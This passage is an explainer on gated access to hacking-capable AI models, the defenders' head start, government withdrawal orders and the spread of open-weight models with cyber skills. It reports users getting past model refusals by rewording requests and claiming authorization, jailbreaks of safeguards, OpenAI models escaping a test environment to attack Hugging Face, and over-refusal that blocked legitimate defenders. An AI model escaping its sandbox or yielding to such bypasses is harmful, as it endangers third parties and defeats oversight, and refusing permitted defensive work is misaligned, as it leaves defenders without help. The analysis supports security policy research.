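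People who passed the identity check got access to existing models with fewer refusals for security work. Those who accepted further checks could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less often and to analyze compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI gave it first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. OpenAI also warned that it might limit access for customers whose use it could not see, such as those who did not let it keep their data.

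OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the tiers with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. The same model wrote one for a verified defender, along with a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to run it against a live website as well.

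In August OpenAI renamed the tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gives access to the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the company's own test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent of them, compared with 57.3 percent for its predecessor. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with its filters and 2.0 percent without them, so for this kind of work Blue is hardly different from ordinary access. The test measures compliance more than skill, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol when OpenAI asked the models to search a codebase and write a good report.

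Anyone who steals a defender's account gets its permissions, so OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1. It also monitors use and makes customers attest that their work is authorized. These measures matter because verifying someone's identity reveals little about their intent. Anthropic's original approach left fewer accounts to monitor but excluded most network defenders. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar, with Anthropic taking applications and OpenAI reserving its most permissive models for approved customers.

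### How much better was Mythos?

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

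Epoch was less sure about the gain in finding flaws. In April, 21 large organizations disclosed 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, and in May they disclosed 262 percent more. But those organizations also had a lot of new money to spend on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools that had already scanned the code.

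Epoch thinks Mythos improved discovery in practice mostly by raising fewer false alarms and estimating severity better. The curl result is consistent with this, because a program that several tools have already searched has few real flaws left to report. Fewer false alarms would help maintainers, whose time is the scarcest resource. But if older models could have found many of the same flaws, some of what Glasswing achieved came from Anthropic's money and attention, which other companies could provide without a restricted model. The main argument for restricting Mythos is its skill at writing exploits, where the jump from older models was clear.

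### What a head start buys

Ee and Kraprayoon compare defenders' head start to a Covid lockdown, which buys time to make and distribute a vaccine. Other researchers call the head start an adaptation buffer. Its length is uncertain, but on June 2 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In August OpenAI delayed a model named Astra because it had reached "critical" hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

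An illustrative example, with invented numbers, helps to show what a given length is worth. Suppose that defenders find a flaw on day 0 and ship a patch on day 60. After that, half of the systems that are still vulnerable install the patch every h days. On any later day t, the share still exposed is:

(1/2)^((t − 60) / h)

| Day attackers gain the capability | Exposed if h = 60 days | Exposed if h = 365 days |
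| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |
| 120 | 50% | 89% |
| 180 | 25% | 80% |
| 240 | 12.5% | 71% |

If attackers catch up on day 120, half of the ordinary systems are still exposed, compared with a quarter if they catch up on day 180. A hospital might be closer to the last column, because it cannot easily switch off a scanner or a patient monitor to update it. In that column, about 80 percent of systems are still exposed on day 180. Restricting access for two more months would reduce that only to 71 percent, while updating at the ordinary rate would reduce it to 25 percent without any extension. In this model, shipping the patch 30 days sooner has the same effect as keeping the capability from attackers for 30 days longer.

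The biggest omission is that a published patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. An attacker who learns of the flaw this way on day 60 does not need an AI model that can find flaws, and every system is exposed at that moment. The attacker still needs an exploit, so it is more useful to restrict AI models' ability to write exploits than their ability to find flaws. This restriction slows down attackers who can write their own exploits or use another model, but does not stop them.

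The example also assumes that attackers gain the capability on a single day and never find the flaw on their own. Some systems will never receive the patch, and new code keeps adding flaws. But a firewall rule can protect a machine before its owner updates it, and attackers will not try to break into every exposed machine.

### Objections to giving some defenders priority

Both programs let private companies decide who gets a security advantage. In April, security vendors outside Glasswing had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both partners in the program. Anthropic can reply that it chose organizations by how many people depend on their code. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people, and fixing an operating system also protects customers who have never heard of the program. OpenAI uses published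 criteria and automated checks, but it still decides who gets its most permissive models. Neither approach gives rejected applicants a way to appeal.

Small and foreign defenders have a related complaint. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that large American firms dominated the first Glasswing group, while hospitals, utilities and port authorities were at the other end of the software ecosystem. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo argues that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organizations and everyone else. Baloo has a commercial interest in the question as an executive at Aisle, a security vendor. The June expansion reached more countries and industries, and patches to shared software help everyone who installs them. But those patches don't fix a hospital's badly configured network, which is where a small defender would most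 need help.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the companies' results. Anthropic follows standard practice in withholding the details of most flaws, since publishing them before users have patched would help attackers. The open-source figures are fairly credible because outside firms confirmed 1,587 findings. No outside firm has published a similar check of the 10,000 flaws that partners counted in their own software, and the partners may not have applied the same standard of severity. Anthropic has promised more detail once patches are widespread.

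Safeguards often block the defenders they are supposed to help. Axios reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to catch some harmless requests and said that they triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average, but security teams probably trigger them more often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic says that the model's safeguards are as strong as before. If so, the company has become better at telling defenders from attackers, which would help everyone who does not qualify for Mythos.

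The best-supported objection is that vulnerabilities are found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic itself now describes checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck. AI can also write patches, but often fails in tests by the password-manager company 1Password, cited by The Hacker News (2026). Models fully fixed the vulnerability without materially changing how the program behaved in only 26.0 percent of cases. In 53.9 percent, the patch left the flaw in place, added a new one or did both. The tests used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed. Organizations that fix their own code also do much better than volunteers who receive reports from strangers. Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of the company's code-scanning product.

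Ee and Kraprayoon accept that access alone is not enough and call for a government-backed effort modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid vaccines. It would first help water, energy and transport operators and the suppliers they share. Developers, security companies and national laboratories would then turn general models into tools that a utility can use, and test them on simulated control systems before they are used on real ones. Finally, governments would pay for engineers to work inside organizations that cannot afford to hire them. A federal health agency already runs a program of more than $40 million to build patching tools for hospitals. In the worked example, this kind of help moves a hospital from the last column toward the middle one, which benefits it more than a longer head start would. But the help is slow, and training enough skilled people could take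 years.

### The government as gatekeeper

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Fable 5. Both models returned on July 1, Fable 5 with a new classifier, a program that screens requests. The classifier blocked the jailbreak "in over 99% of cases," according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). An attacker who keeps trying may still get through unless Anthropic notices and bans the account.

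The government was reasonably worried that a jailbroken Fable could give the public much of what Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. But the directive suspended all access, so those defenders also lost Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. An order covering only Fable would have dealt with the jailbreak and let defenders keep their head start.

Ten days before the withdrawal, Executive Order 14409 had called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice because the government had forced one company to withdraw its models and asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. In November 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported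 that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Developers therefore cannot tell in advance which test results would delay a model, and defenders cannot plan for its release.

There are good arguments for some government role. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that developers design their access programs without a full view of the threats, while the government has classified intelligence about them. An article in War on the Rocks calls for verified, logged access for federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors, with a way to add defenders quickly in an emergency. Officials could share intelligence with developers and arrange this access without deciding when each model reaches the public.

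The June directive took effect quickly because Anthropic runs its models as a service and could switch them off, which no one can do to a model whose parameters people have already downloaded.

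## Do open-weight models help attackers or defenders more?

A government has four ways to respond when a developer is about to publish a model that is good at hacking. It can allow the release, delay it, restrict it, or let it go ahead while officials monitor what such models can do and prepare for attacks. Developers can also delay a release voluntarily, as the Chinese company Z.ai did in August 2026. It announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but withheld the weights (the model's parameters) for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay.

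### The marginal-risk test

The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model is the harm it adds to what attackers could already do with closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary hacking tools. Criminals already have plenty of scam emails to copy, so a model that can write one adds almost no risk. The added risk may be large if a model writes working exploits for people who could not write their own. Benefits likewise count only if defenders could not already get them elsewhere.

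In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights in response to Executive Order 14110. NTIA applied the marginal-risk test and recommended no restrictions for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It also saw clear benefits in open weights, which let small companies, universities and nonprofits study and adapt a model without its developer's permission. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence about the most capable models, judge it against thresholds, and restrict access if the risks became large enough.

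How much an open-weight release helps attackers depends partly on how well closed models' safeguards work. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the man reworded the request, insisted the work was authorized, and got the help. An open-weight model would have given him little extra help.

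Newer safeguards may be harder to bypass. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so an outside test would be more convincing. If the result holds, better safeguards on closed models have raised the marginal risk of open ones, because an attacker blocked by Claude's safeguards can now use GLM-5.3 instead.

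### How far behind are they?

In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AISI looked for closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

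The models first attempted 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a website or analyzing a compiled program, five times each. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight called for experts with ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

AISI then tested the models on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro,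 although V4-Pro did not get as far.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, and an attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there could fail against a guarded company. When a model stalls partway, AISI cannot tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which may make them look slightly weaker than they are.

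On October 16 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its index of hacking benchmarks. The gap had not necessarily grown since July. AISI had tested an older open-weight model, and its results ranged from four months to almost seven depending on the kind of test, so a different mix of tests could explain the whole difference between the two estimates. Closed models had also made an unusually large jump in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI had warned that its figures did not predict how soon open-weight models would match it. Open-weight models may also be further behind in hacking than in other areas, since Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability.

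In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that, given 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the most capable closed models, with safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. In a separate test, Kimi K3 did complete the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

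*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the Kimi K3 result as a sign that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants. But that result was out of date within a month. The same article gives Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 on that benchmark as 54.4 percent, compared with about 32 percent for Kimi K3 and 78.0 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports another comparison, in which GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3 still finds longer attacks harder. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

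### From public fix to working exploit

The lag offers less protection once defenders have published a fix. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and Epoch AI tested whether an attacker could use GLM-5.3 to attack users in that interval. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, summary), published on October 29, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. The exploits could have stolen files and saved passwords from someone who only opened a malicious web page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing and took no more than two days to produce.

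An attacker starting from nothing would need more than $1,000, since Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second flaw that was not public. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, which should make later attacks harder.

The result means that the patch gap becomes dangerous as soon as a fix is public, which can be before users have any update to install. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix is already public when one version ships but only reaches users in the next, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has five days left to use it. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions to finished ones faster. Keeping fixes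 private is awkward for open-source projects whose volunteers review each other's work in public, and moving faster raises the risk of breaking something. The gap is also easier to close for Firefox, which mostly updates itself, than for PHP.

Mythos Preview had this ability before GLM-5.3. Anthropic reported that the model built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, and 8 more from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The open release of GLM-5.3 made the ability available to people whom Anthropic would never have approved.

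### What attackers gain

Nobody can monitor, repair or withdraw every copy of an open-weight model, and users can often remove its refusals with a little more training. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 after the jailbreak, but Z.ai cannot add one to copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. Companies that host open-weight models could watch for misuse, but none interfered with Epoch's experiment. Epoch had described its work as a security exercise, as the man in Addis Ababa had described his.

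In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe considers monitoring the most important thing defenders lose when attackers use open-weight models. A closed service keeps logs, so attackers who trick the model today may still reveal their methods, goals and targets when someone reads the logs later. Saxe thinks this risk discouraged many attackers from using AI agents until the release of GLM-5.2, which they can run privately on eight data-center chips. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

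Saxe has no count of the attackers deterred by logs, and the Addis Ababa case shows that logs do not deter everyone. That attacker was careless enough to edit a resume on the server used for the attacks. Logs probably do discourage intelligence services and professional gangs, which are more careful and can do more damage.

There is little public evidence of harm from open-weight models so far. Blanco cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban, but it does so only a little, because a privately run model leaves no record with a provider and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. The firewall campaign that followed the PHP disclosure later that month left traces of both open-weight and closed models.

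In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer. If so, giving both the same model on the same day would help the gang first.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines, which keeps confidential code and data in-house. They can adapt it to their systems, and no vendor can change it, raise its price or retire it. This independence fits Buterin's d/acc.

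An open-weight model helped Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models and datasets, investigate a break-in in July 2026 by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. To analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, its staff first tried closed models, which blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

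Other defenders have met the same obstacle. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that a team's request for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker triggered Fable 5's safeguards, and that GPT-5.6 Sol also refused the team's security requests.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an emergency. Vetted access, such as OpenAI's program, could solve refusals, but a company would still have to send its stolen passwords to an outsider during a break-in. The job was mostly reading, and a model several months behind the frontier did it well, so the case supports keeping models like GLM-5.2 available more than it supports releasing stronger ones.

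The low cost of open-weight models probably helps defenders more than attackers. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal who expects a ransom can afford the higher price, but a volunteer who wants to check a small software library after every change often cannot. The savings shrink for anyone who wants to keep their data private by running the model themselves, because the largest models need expensive hardware. A small hospital would have to rent that hardware and trust the owner with its data.

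Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. It also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

Open-weight models thus give defenders a tool they lacked for reading logs, scanning their own code and handling secrets. Extra skill at writing exploits helps attackers more, since vetted defenders already have better closed models for that work and can often fix a flaw without a complete exploit. But GLM-5.3 suggests that the two sets of skills come together, so developers may not be able to release the first without the second. Z.ai trained the model to find flaws, and its score for exploiting them also more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company had not intended that increase.

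### Does a few months' delay still matter?

Uren argued on June 26 that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos moot. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and said governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That would mean spending less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and private systems.

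His claim about the models was premature. In June the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out before Mythos Preview's large jump. Fasano and colleagues identify GLM-5.3 as the first open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview. Its weights came out about 143 days after Project Glasswing started.

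The earlier worked example, with its patch on day 60, gives a rough estimate of how much those days helped defenders. By day 143, the share of systems still exposed would have fallen from 100 percent to 38 percent if half of the remaining ones update every 60 days, or to 85 percent if half update every year. Z.ai's two-week delay accounts for a small part of this drop. Without it, attackers would have had the weights on day 129, with 45 percent of systems still exposed at the faster update rate and 88 percent at the slower one.

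These figures leave out flaws that published patches reveal, and GLM-5.3 can now exploit such flaws within days. They still show that the head start helped organizations that patch. Uren is nearly right about organizations that hardly patch, because a few months make little difference to them.

By the time GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview on some tests, selected defenders had Mythos 5. As long as developers keep giving their newest models to defenders first, each generation brings a new head start of several months. Saxe and Uren both worry that governments will restrict access during those months, when defenders need to use their head start. Saxe would accept some attackers reaching closed models if many more defenders do, since the attackers' use would at least be visible. A developer can follow that advice and still restrict its most dangerous model for a few months if it quickly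 approves more defenders.

### What one country can restrict

The leading open-weight models are Chinese. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight models. In late July the White House accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that possible responses included sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations to which American companies need a license to export. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, adds that Beijing was reportedly considering its own export controls.

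On July 24, American companies responded to the threat of restrictions with a joint statement, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir were among the first 25 signatories, according to Fortune (2026). The statement compares open weights to open-source software, which many businesses distrusted in the 1980s and which now supports most of the internet. The comparison is incomplete because publishing a program's code lets more people find and fix its flaws, while the main worry about a hacking model is what it can do to other people's software. The statement also argues that closed models can be breached or misused, which is a fair point, since OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face in July.

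The signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models. On the other side, Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers to free models. Uren cites a source close to the Trump administration who said that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. OpenAI has appeared on both sides. It later joined the statement's signatories, who numbered 235 by August 2, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. On August 17 its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." These interests do not make either side wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to tests by AISI, CAISI and Epoch than to the companies' own tests.

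An American ban on open-weight models would do little to stop attackers. Criminals would ignore it, foreign services could keep hosting the models, and copies already exist. Law-abiding American defenders would lose the kind of tool that Hugging Face used. Restricting only American models is hard to justify under the marginal-risk test while Chinese open-weight models are better, because attackers could use those instead. Export controls on chips might slow Chinese developers' future work, but they would not remove models already released.

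China has more power over the next release because it can order its own companies to keep the weights private. It has promoted open models as a public good and a way to win users abroad, but Uren doubts that a government so concerned with control will tolerate freely available hacking tools for long. If Beijing stopped the releases, defenders everywhere would lose a source of cheap models, while Chinese intelligence services could still use the unreleased ones.

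Governments can monitor Chinese open-weight models without an agreement with China, but the results are more useful to defenders if they come out before the weights do. AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, which gave defenders a short warning. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, about three weeks after the model became available to download. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release does not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web.
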